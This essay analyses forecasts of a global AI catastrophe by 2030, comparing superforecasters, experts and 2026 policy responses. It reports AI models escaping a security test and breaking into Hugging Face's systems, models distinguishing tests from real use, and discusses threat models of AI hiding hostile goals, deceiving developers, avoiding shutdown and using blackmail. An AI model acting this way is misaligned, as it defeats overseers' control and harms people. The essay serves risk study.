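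Research on wars also suggests how a small disaster becomes a huge one. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tracks yearly battle deaths in conflicts between 1946 and 2008. Deaths sometimes rose tenfold or a hundredfold from one year to the next, and falls of the same size were about equally common. A few wars had several large increases and became enormous. A model without escalation produced too few large wars. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between countries remained at risk of getting worse. An AI disaster could escalate too, for example if one government blamed another for an automated attack on its power grid and retaliated.

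Loss of control can also do little damage, as when AI models escaped a security test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. More capable models with the same fault might do much more, in which case the break-in and a global catastrophe would be the same kind of event, differing in severity.

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette makes the general case for two processes. He calls an extreme event a "dragon-king" if an additional mechanism made it larger than the power law for smaller events of the same kind would predict. Paris, for example, is several times too large for the pattern that other French cities follow, because of centuries of centralised government. Similarly, the many small cracks in a material under strain follow a power law, but the final break releases far more energy than any of them.

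Feedback can make extreme events far more common than a calculation based on ordinary events predicts. Sornette's example is the Nasdaq share index, which falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If daily losses were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in 4 million years. Yet markets around the world have had many crashes that large within a few decades, because in a crash one day's losses help to cause the next day's. An AI system that used each improvement to make the next one would create the same kind of feedback.

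None of this establishes that AI has a dragon-king. In *Dragon-kings*, Sornette and Ouillon (2012) see clear evidence of such events in many systems but call the subject "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce. There are no data on AI disasters with thousands of deaths. The slow fall in the forecasts is at most evidence of what forecasters believe, and it may not be evidence even of that. If the workshop's participants thought in whole percentages and would have settled on 0.2% after more reflection, the exponent would be 0.39 instead of 0.19, only slightly below the lower estimates for wars.

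The two camps in the adversarial collaboration started from assumptions that fit the two views. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. In that comparison, the danger comes from a change in who holds power, which a record of earlier accidents would give little warning of.

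The two views also differ on how useful small disasters are for predicting a huge one. If small and huge disasters lie on one continuous scale, more small ones mean a higher chance of a huge one. In Clauset and Woodard's power-law forecast, the chance of another attack like September 11 within a decade rises from 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year to 94% with 10,000. For AI, if ordinary disasters follow the pattern of wars, doubling their number would raise the superforecasters' 0.01% to nearly 0.02%. It would raise the workshop's 2% only to about 2.04%, because nearly all of that forecast would come from a process that can't be measured by counting smaller disasters.

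## Why do most forecasters think a global AI catastrophe by 2030 is unlikely?

Four conditions for a global catastrophe recur in forecasters' written arguments from the 2022 tournament and the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Sufficiently capable AI has to exist in time, there has to be a method of killing hundreds of millions of people, an AI system or a person has to use that method, and defences have to fail.

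Most of these arguments concern human extinction by 2100. Some of the skeptics' points are weaker when applied to a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, because most people could survive it. Nearly all of their points are stronger when the deadline is 2030.

### Capable AI would have to arrive in time

According to Hadshar's summary of what the tournament's teams wrote, doubters argued that larger models might stop bringing large improvements, in which case researchers would need new breakthroughs. They also argued that past forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted and that AI might begin to improve itself.

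The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration expected powerful AI eventually. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% for the concerned group. The groups differed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

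Skeptics expected such a long delay partly because the last few percent of tasks might be the hardest to automate, as they have been for self-driving cars. They also argued that physical skills might lag behind mental ones and that businesses take years to adopt new technology. The concerned group answered that AI as good as human researchers would quickly help build better AI. They also argued that it wouldn't need robots, because it could work through computers or use bribes and blackmail to get people to act for it.

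Events since then have supported the concerned group's view on mental skills. Superforecasters in the tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected this in 2030. Leading systems reached that standard in 2025, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*. But a mathematics contest doesn't test the skeptics' claims about robots, factories and slow adoption.

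### There would have to be a way to kill hundreds of millions

Tournament participants who thought a catastrophe was possible mentioned biological and nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains, and technologies not yet invented. Doubters replied that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves, and that millions live in very remote places.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined the physical difficulty with an engineer and a mathematician. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team left aside whether an AI would want to exterminate humanity and asked only whether it could, by means of nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Disease or extreme heating of the climate could conceivably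 kill everyone, but only through an immense and deliberate effort. An AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without human support after society began to collapse

This argument is strong against extinction but weaker against a global catastrophe. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. But that disease would kill about ten times the number needed to count as a global catastrophe. An AI that caused the deaths of a tenth of humanity wouldn't have to survive the collapse of society, and it might be pursuing some other aim or following a person's orders. It would still need to control dangerous physical systems and act secretly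 or quickly enough that people couldn't stop it.

The skeptics' forecasts show that the difficulty of killing everyone matters a lot to them. They thought AI was about eight times as likely to kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100 as to cause an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group thought it only 1.6 times as likely. Many in the concerned group thought an AI able to kill most people would have little reason to spare the rest.

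A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that causing extinction would be much easier once people had lost control. An AI in charge could order some people to kill others, and it could take as long as it liked. This may be a good reply to RAND about the distant future, but it doesn't make a catastrophe by 2030 more likely, because people would first have to lose control within four years, and an AI with unlimited time wouldn't need to act at once.

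### Someone or something would have to use it

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration disagreed most sharply about what goals an AI would have. Skeptics argued that an AI could have a vast number of possible goals, few of which involve killing people. One compared humanity to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but don't try to exterminate worldwide. Skeptics also pointed out that violence and deception take resources and are risky for whoever attempts them, and that a system trained on human writing would probably absorb some human values.

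The concerned group relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. An AI might kill people because they were in its way, or as a side effect of using the resources they need to live. Even if its makers trained it towards a harmless goal, it might learn a different one that produced the same behaviour during training.

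The cockroach comparison is less reassuring about a global catastrophe than about extinction, because people have destroyed well over a tenth of many animal populations without trying to eliminate them. But the skeptics mainly replied that such arguments show only that dangerous goals are possible. One skeptic gave a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, and thought a few other skeptics would find even that too high.

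The median forecasts for extinction by 2100 show where the disagreement lies:

| How AI causes extinction | Concerned group | Skeptic group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does so intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| The AI does so unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People deliberately misuse it | 0.5% | 0.03% | about 17 |

The groups disagreed much less about human misuse, which doesn't depend on theories about an AI's goals. Misuse may also account for a larger share of the risk by 2030, since a person could use AI to cause a catastrophe before AI had dangerous aims of its own. However, very few people want to kill hundreds of millions of others, and those who do would still need the means.

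### Defences would have to fail

Some tournament participants expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Others thought companies and governments would hand over control anyway because AI would be much more efficient. Some expected AI to strengthen security and help with safety research, while others thought safety work was falling behind. An AI might also need to succeed only once, so its opponents would have to stop every attempt.

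Skeptics in the adversarial collaboration argued that very good safeguards could be enough even if they weren't perfect. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for example because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put this chance at 4%. Its members thought competition would push companies to take risks, and one called the leading laboratories reckless.

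Even so, the concerned group took governments' responses seriously. Six of its 11 members lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of those six cited the growing attention to AI risk in spring 2023. One of the three cut a forecast from 60% to 30%.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the US government temporarily cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, which shows that a government can act quickly. But these models were already public, and a restriction on one company doesn't stop its rivals. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous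 ability before release.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster or the steps to safety

People can agree about each condition and still disagree about the overall probability of catastrophe, because there are two ways to combine the steps, which a concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration called "default-success" and "default-failure". Skeptics assumed that humanity would survive unless a long series of things went wrong, so they multiplied the probabilities of those failures. The concerned group instead multiplied the probabilities of a long series of successes, because they assumed that humanity would perish without all of them.

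Suppose that there are four safeguards against a catastrophe, with a 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% chance of failing. If all four have to fail, the chance of a catastrophe is:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24%

If all four have to work, humanity is safe only when none of them fails, and the chance of a catastrophe is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 70%

The four numbers are the same, but the second answer is about 290 times the first. Similarly, a burglar has to open all four locks if they are on one door, but only one if they are on four separate doors to the house.

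Both calculations also assume that the safeguards fail independently. But an AI that deceived its developers would probably be more likely to deceive a government inspector too. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the chance that all four safeguards fail rises to 10%, and the chance that at least one fails falls to 40%. The two methods then differ by a factor of four, so much of the original gap between them comes from assuming independence.

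Multiplying the steps to disaster doesn't guarantee a tiny result, either. Hadshar cites an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith of the chance that AI systems will seek power in harmful ways by 2070, for instance by causing more than $1 trillion in damage. Carlsmith multiplied four steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
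3. It is much harder to build a safe version than a dangerous one that still looks attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems go on to seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).

The product is about 14%. With the same method, the skeptics would have reached a far lower figure because they would give some of the steps much smaller probabilities.

Cases where a single safeguard failed can help show whether a catastrophe would require several failures or only one. In July 2026, AI models escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, but nobody died. This fits the view that several safeguards would have to fail, at least with today's AI. The concerned group could answer that a far more capable system would get past the remaining safeguards by itself.

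Participants also looked for evidence that could change their minds by the end of 2030. The best question they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and such a finding would lead them to raise their forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, but without such a finding would lower their forecast of catastrophe only from 25% to about 23%. On average, learning the answer would close only 5% of the gap between the forecasts of a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

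The rest of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argues that the concerned group needs long theoretical arguments because it is predicting a break with history. Another replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to convince forecasters with good records is a bad sign. History is a limited guide here. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected past cases that might serve as a starting point for forecasts, but called superhuman AI unprecedented in a real sense.

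The deadline favours the skeptics' method, because even someone who thinks superhuman AI would normally lead to catastrophe has to multiply that risk by the chance that such AI arrives before 2030 ends. If that chance is 25%, a 70% risk of catastrophe once such AI exists becomes a 17.5% risk overall. The probability is lower still if the catastrophe might take longer than the few months or years left before the deadline.

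### How much of the century's risk comes before 2031

The forecasts for 2100 show how much the short horizon matters. The last column gives the share of each group's forecast risk through 2100 that falls by the end of 2030.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2100 | Share by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.01% | 2.13% | 0.5% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 0.35% | 12% | 3% |
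| 2026 panel, slow progress | 0.08% | 2% | 4% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | 1% | 10% | 10% |

If the risk were the same every year, about 10% of the tournament's total would come by 2030, and about 6% of the panel's, which started later. Both of the tournament's groups put much less than 10% of their total by 2030, so they must have expected most of the risk to come later. Only the panel's forecast under rapid progress gives the years to 2030 more than an equal share, and even in that forecast nine-tenths of the risk comes after 2030.

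The short horizon only partly explains the low forecasts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Extinction is less likely than a global catastrophe, but these figures show that many superforecasters thought humanity would very probably survive three decades alongside such AI.

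### How the speed of AI progress changes the figure

The expert panel's forecasts for 2030 depend mainly on how quickly AI improves. The panel's median probability of a catastrophe is 1% if progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. An expert who accepts these medians and gives rapid progress a 25% chance, with slow progress otherwise, reaches a total of about 0.3%. About four-fifths of this total comes from the rapid scenario. The total would rise to 0.54% if the expert gave rapid progress a 50% chance, and to 0.77% at 75%.

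Multiplying the median answers to two questions gives only a rough estimate of the median combined probability, because the expert with the middle answer to one question may have an extreme answer to the other. For example, three experts might give rapid progress a 10%, 25% and 60% chance, and put the risk in that case at 1%, 5% and 0.1% respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.25%, but multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 0.1%, 1.25% and 0.06%, which have a median of 0.1%.

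*Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel's average predictions in 2025 were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The 2026 survey's published results don't include a risk figure for moderate progress. If it were 0.28%, halfway between 0.08% and 1% on a logarithmic scale, the total risk would be about 0.4%.

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe about 12 times as likely by 2030 but only five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, most plausibly because slow progress until 2030 postpones some of the danger without removing it. AI that is only a capable assistant in 2030 could still become far more powerful by 2050, though governments and companies would have had more time to prepare. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

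Another of the panel's forecasts suggests that a 25% chance of rapid progress might be too high. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, the median expert gave artificial general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did arrive, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Together these imply a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's rapid scenario is even harder to reach because it includes physical tasks. An expert who gave that scenario a 10% chance by 2030 would put the total risk at about 0.17%.

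But the panel's forecasts of AI progress were already starting to look too slow. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on May 8, while the survey was still open.

Some prominent doubters had changed their minds by late 2026, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that AI companies were teaching models skills one at a time, such as using a web browser, which would make little sense if they were close to a system that learned as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Rapid advances in mathematics were a major reason he changed his mind.

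The researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait, telling Patel in a 2025 interview that artificial general intelligence was about three decades away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's timeline seems to have shortened by about 15 years, though artificial general intelligence and full automation may not be exactly the same achievement.

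Someone who shared Patel's new expectations and was certain of them would reach about 1% for a global catastrophe by 2030, using the panel's figure for rapid progress. Erdil's 20% gives a much lower result:

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.08% ≈ 0.26%

However, this probably understates the effect of early arrival. The panel's rapid scenario describes what AI can do in 2030, but AI might have reached that level only recently. If it did so before 2029, people would live with such AI for at least two full years before the end of 2030. The panel's median under rapid progress rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. Two more years at that rate would raise the 1% to 1.4%, still below the workshop's 2%. To reach 2%, a forecaster would also have to think each year with such AI is more dangerous than the panel thinks it is.

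Nobody can be sure that AI progress will be rapid. Bengio and colleagues thought progress could plausibly slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a "Take-Off" scenario, in which competition takes priority over safety and systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks.

### Why a moderate catastrophe needs so much less

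These conditions are easily met for a moderate AI catastrophe. AI that can cause one already exists. A thief or a careless employee can set one off through an ordinary computer network without intending a disaster. Defences have to fail only once, in one place, perhaps for only a few days.

Bengio and colleagues found that people were already using AI for scams, blackmail and cyberattacks. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so there are many chances for something to go badly wrong. If criminals and careless users together caused 1,000 serious incidents a year for seven years, and each incident independently had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of becoming a moderate catastrophe, the probability of at least one moderate catastrophe would be about 80%. A safeguard could therefore work almost every time and still not prevent one.

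Smaller harms also depend much less on the speed of AI progress. The panel expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and about half as much again, $70 billion, if it is rapid. The chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 is twelve times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Even with slow progress, the expected cybercrime losses are more than twice those of 2025.

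## Would a smaller disaster make a global one less likely?

Smaller AI disasters are much easier to cause than a global catastrophe, so they will probably come first, and people may learn from them. If an AI failure killed 60 people or closed a country's hospitals for a week, voters might demand safeguards that prevented something far worse. A high probability of a moderate catastrophe could then be one reason the probability of a global one is low.

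A smaller disaster would make a global one less likely only if it happened early enough, governments or companies responded to it, and their response reduced the larger danger. Forecasters have given some support to each of these ideas, but most of those who estimated the danger of a global disaster after a smaller one thought it would be higher.

### What the workshop expected from a warning shot

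Participants at the 2023 workshop raised this idea repeatedly, according to Aldred. They thought a moderate catastrophe could be a "galvanizing event" that won support for policies most politicians considered too extreme. They gave a 30% chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a moderate catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise.

The workshop's story about terrorists who blackmail politicians shows how such a response might unfold. Every major news outlet covers the plot, and governments begin to cooperate. The United States proposes a treaty that bans the largest training runs. China resists at first but joins because only members can buy the necessary chips. The chips are built so that the authorities can track their use and shut them down remotely.

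The participants were much less hopeful than this story. They gave only a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring openness between them about large training runs, a far weaker measure than a ban. They gave a 70% chance that the United States would not limit computing power by 2025, even after a moderate catastrophe.

Participants also saw a drawback to such limits. If the leading companies couldn't pull ahead by using more computing power, more rivals could keep up. Participants put the chance of more than ten developers at the forefront in 2030 at 68% with limits and 51% without. They still thought the limits would probably do more good than harm, because the limits would slow AI progress.

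The United States did not adopt limits of this kind by the deadline. This is little evidence for or against the 30% forecast, which can be scored only if a moderate catastrophe happened first, and the clearest candidates for such a catastrophe are from 2026.

The two forecasts can also show how much of the gap between 80% and 2% this response could explain. Suppose that the same 30% and 10% applied up to 2030, and that limits on computing power would prevent every global catastrophe. The chance of having no limits would be 70% after a moderate catastrophe and 90% otherwise. With an 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe, the overall chance of having no limits would be:

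0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%

If moderate catastrophes had no effect on policy, it would be 90%. The workshop's 2% would then have been about 2.4%, and the gap 33-fold instead of 40-fold. Other policies could add to the effect, but to explain the whole gap, nearly every moderate catastrophe would have to be on course to become a global one, and the response would have to stop 39 out of 40 of them.

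### Forecasts of the danger after a disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration asked participants how their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 would change if particular events happened by 2030. The table gives the medians for three questions about disasters and two about possible responses. "Escalating" means two AI disasters within three years, with a higher threshold for the second.

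| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Concerned group: if it happens / if not | Skeptic group: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning shot | 10 minutes | 32% / 22% | 0.25% / 0.1% |
| Escalating warning shots | 10 minutes | 37% / 23% | 0.32% / 0.1% |
| Escalating warning shots | 1 hour | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| US government adopts at least 5 of 12 proposed AI policies | 1 hour | 18% / 28% | 0.1% / 0.14% |
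| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 10 minutes | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.1% |

Participants gave a forecast only for the case in which the event happens. Rosenberg and colleagues used each participant's overall forecast and their probability of the event to calculate the forecast for the case in which it doesn't happen.

Seven of the eight concerned participants who answered would raise their forecast after a single warning shot, as would five of the eight skeptics. The concerned group was more confident that policy would help. All 11 of its members would lower their forecast if the US government adopted the five policies, but five of the 11 skeptics wouldn't change theirs.

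Very few people produced the concerned group's reversal on escalating warning shots. In the quick forecasts, six of eight participants would have raised their estimate and two would have lowered it. In the longer forecasts, three of seven would have raised it and four would have lowered it. One participant put the chance of catastrophe after escalating warning shots at 90%, and another at 6%. With only seven answers spread so widely, the median of 17% depends heavily on whose answer falls in the middle.

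The skeptics' answers are more consistent. Their median rose in both versions, and thirteenfold after an hour's thought. Eight of the 11 would have raised their forecast. They had expected AI to do little serious harm by 2030 and society to respond well to any early signs of danger. Two growing disasters would suggest that they were wrong about both.

The question about escalating disasters is not a fair test of whether warnings help, because people answering it had to imagine a world in which the first disaster did not prevent a larger one within three years. If a warning shot led to excellent safeguards and nothing worse followed, it would not count. The question about a single warning shot is fairer. Both groups' medians rose on that question too, though nobody spent more than about ten minutes on it.

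### A warning shot without any deaths

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their views.

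One of the most informative questions concerned an "administrative disempowerment warning shot". It asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do at least one of the following:

- freeze assets that affect at least 1% of the population or are worth at least 0.5% of the country's annual output, for over a year
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
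- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

On average, learning the answer would remove 3.55% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, the second-highest score. The best of the popular questions taken from existing forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. A high score means that the event is reasonably likely and would matter to the forecaster's estimate, but it doesn't show whether the event would make them more or less worried. The interviewers mostly looked for signs of rising danger, so it would probably make them more worried.

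The question these forecasters found most informative, with a score of 6.34%, was about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response. The inclusion of a failed response fits the skeptics' reaction to escalating disasters. But the evidence is weak, because there were only eight forecasters and some of the study's forecasts took no more than a minute.

### What a disaster reveals and what it causes

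A forecaster can believe that a smaller disaster would lead to useful safeguards and still be more worried about a global one after seeing it. The smaller disaster would be evidence that AI was already more dangerous than the forecaster had thought, which could raise their estimate of the risk by more than the safeguards lowered it. Similarly, a mild heart attack may persuade someone to take medicine and stop smoking, but people who have had one are still more likely to die of heart disease than people who haven't.

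A simple example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that the world might be one of two kinds, and that nobody knows which:

| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is the real one | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of a warning shot | 40% | 8% |
| Risk of a global catastrophe if nobody responds | 20% | 1% |

The overall chance of a warning shot is:

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 8% = 16%

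The dangerous world contributes 10 of those 16 percentage points. Someone who sees a warning shot should therefore raise their probability of living in the dangerous world from 25% to 62.5%. Before any response, the risk of a global catastrophe is then:

0.625 × 20% + 0.375 × 1% ≈ 12.9%

If the response to a warning shot cuts the risk by a third in both worlds, the remaining risk is about 8.6%. If there is no warning shot, the probability that we are in the dangerous world falls to about 18%, and the risk is about 4.4% even with no response. The risk after a warning shot is therefore nearly twice as high, even though the response reduced it. The response would have to cut the risk by about two-thirds to make the two equal.

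Although the warning shot is bad news, the policy response to it is still worth having. It lowers the risk averaged over all these possibilities from 5.75% to about 5.1%.

A cut of a third is an assumption, but some forecasters expected policy to have effects of a similar size. The workshop's participants thought the 90% chance of AI agents improving their own software would fall to 60% if the United States restricted programs' access to models and banned Americans from publishing the most powerful ones for anyone to download. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's medians imply that if the five US policies were certain instead of 36% likely, the risk of existential catastrophe would fall by about a quarter, from 24% to 18%. This calculation attributes the whole difference between the group's two forecasts to the policies, which is doubtful.

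A government might adopt strict policies because AI has become frightening, so the policies would also be evidence about the danger. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took such evidence into account instead of trying to isolate the effect of each event. The concerned group could therefore have given 32% after a warning shot while believing that the response would help, but the figure doesn't show that they believed this. To find out, an organiser would have to ask forecasters to estimate the effect of the response while holding the underlying danger fixed.

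### Would governments respond in time?

Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel expected "warning events to trigger protective mandates" before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A skeptic in the adversarial collaboration compared society to an immune system, because people react when something bad happens and the next attempt meets stronger defences. This forecaster therefore didn't consider a harmful AI incident enough reason to expect a catastrophe. The skeptic added that, paradoxically, worrying more about AI may make everyone safer, because people then do more about it.

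One concerned participant replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that governments have known about dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change for decades without dealing with them adequately. Companies also have a financial reason to continue developing AI. A firm that sees a small chance of causing a catastrophe and a larger chance of becoming very rich may take the gamble, because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger.

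Another skeptic took a middle position, that a limited disaster could reduce the risk of a global one if it caused enough alarm, but that harm that continued or grew worse would be a reason to worry more. This seems the most sensible way to interpret a real disaster, because what governments and companies do in the following year or two may be more informative than the disaster itself.

### What governments did in 2026

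The US government took its most forceful steps before the year's best-known AI incident. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

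These steps cannot have been a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which became public in July, and no other AI disaster seems to have prompted them. They suggest that a government may act because of what a model can do, before the model has done much harm. California and New York also passed their laws on advanced AI in 2025 without waiting for a disaster.

Milder measures followed the break-ins. On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum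 standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

The accord may have been a response to the break-ins, but the timing doesn't prove it. AI researchers also publicly warned about human extinction in September, and the government had been working on access to new models since June.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further. In September they introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reports that Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

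This record gives the warning-shot argument only modest support. Governments can act within weeks, and the incidents may have helped produce an agreement on auditors. But the workshop's participants had in mind limits on the computing power used for training, which neither the order nor the accord imposes, and the accord relies on companies to keep their word. The bill comes closest to the workshop's scenario, but it has not passed.

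The argument has not had a real test, because none of the incidents of 2026 did damage that most people would call a disaster. A government that responds mildly to a break-in with no known deaths might respond very differently to a power failure that killed 500 people. It is also too early to judge the response to that autumn's cyberattacks, since legislatures rarely pass major laws within a few weeks.

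The 2026 panel's forecasts suggest that stronger action is plausible but may come late. The median expert put the chance of a major government restricting an AI system's first release at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters also gave 50% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the June action against Anthropic's already public models, but GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because OpenAI agreed to a request.

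Experts who expected an early restriction gave reasons other than a disaster. They thought models were already dangerous enough, because Anthropic had chosen to withhold one, and they pointed to enforcement powers in the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date thought companies' own restraint would replace government action. They also said that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may release it. A restriction by 2030 would therefore not show that a smaller disaster had led governments to act, and restricting one release might do little to prevent a global catastrophe.

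### A catastrophe without a warning

The argument fails if the first serious AI disaster is also the global one. Many skeptics expected dangers to become obvious while people could still deal with them. But one concerned participant, who forecast a 60% chance of an existential catastrophe, thought a very capable system with harmful goals would have good reason to hide them until it could achieve them.

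Most people in both groups would become more worried if METR found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but this participant would lower their forecast from 60% to 3%. The participant reasoned that a system that openly showed such abilities would probably be on humanity's side, because a hostile one clever enough to win wouldn't reveal itself to its testers. On this view, a lack of alarming incidents is only weak evidence of safety.

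One skeptic replied that AI systems would be bad at deceiving people long before they were good at it, so somebody would catch an early attempt. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this, because people discovered it and traced it to OpenAI's models. But those models were not trying to take over the world, and models are getting better at telling when they are being tested.

Speed matters as much as secrecy. If AI went from causing minor trouble to being beyond human control within a few months, a warning could be useless because laws and treaties usually take years. With a 2030 deadline, a disaster in 2029 would leave governments little more than a year to agree on a response and put it into effect.

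In the two-world example, about 3.7 of the 5.75 percentage points of risk come from futures with no warning shot, where the response never happens. If the dangerous world gave a warning only 10% of the time instead of 40%, the same response would reduce the overall risk from 5.75% to just 5.6%.

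## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

Nobody can fully score the workshop's two main forecasts until their deadline passes. But the same people also predicted nearer, more ordinary events, as did participants in the 2022 tournament and the adversarial collaboration, and the outcomes of many of those predictions are now known.

### How the workshop's other forecasts turned out

Aldred reports a 15% chance that companies would have to report large training runs by 2026. In October 2023, five months after the forecast appeared, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made companies tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is unclear whether the forecast event happened, because Aldred's summary doesn't specify whether the requirement had to be in force at the deadline or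 only at some point before it.

Participants also gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027. Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, roughly matched it in July 2024. The conditions in Meta's licence may mean that Llama isn't strictly open source, but DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025 under a licence with almost no conditions, was clearly better than the GPT-4 of 2023.

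The third forecast was a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constrain the development or deployment of AI before 2027. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain limits. This arguably counts as such a commitment, although the companies would set the limits themselves and none had to slow down at the time.

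The outcomes of two more forecasts are clearer. Participants gave a 40% chance that both main candidates would meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 presidential debate. Kamala Harris mentioned it in passing and Donald Trump did not discuss it. They also gave an 8.5% chance that by 2025 the US president would publicly oppose a race to develop AI, which didn't happen either.

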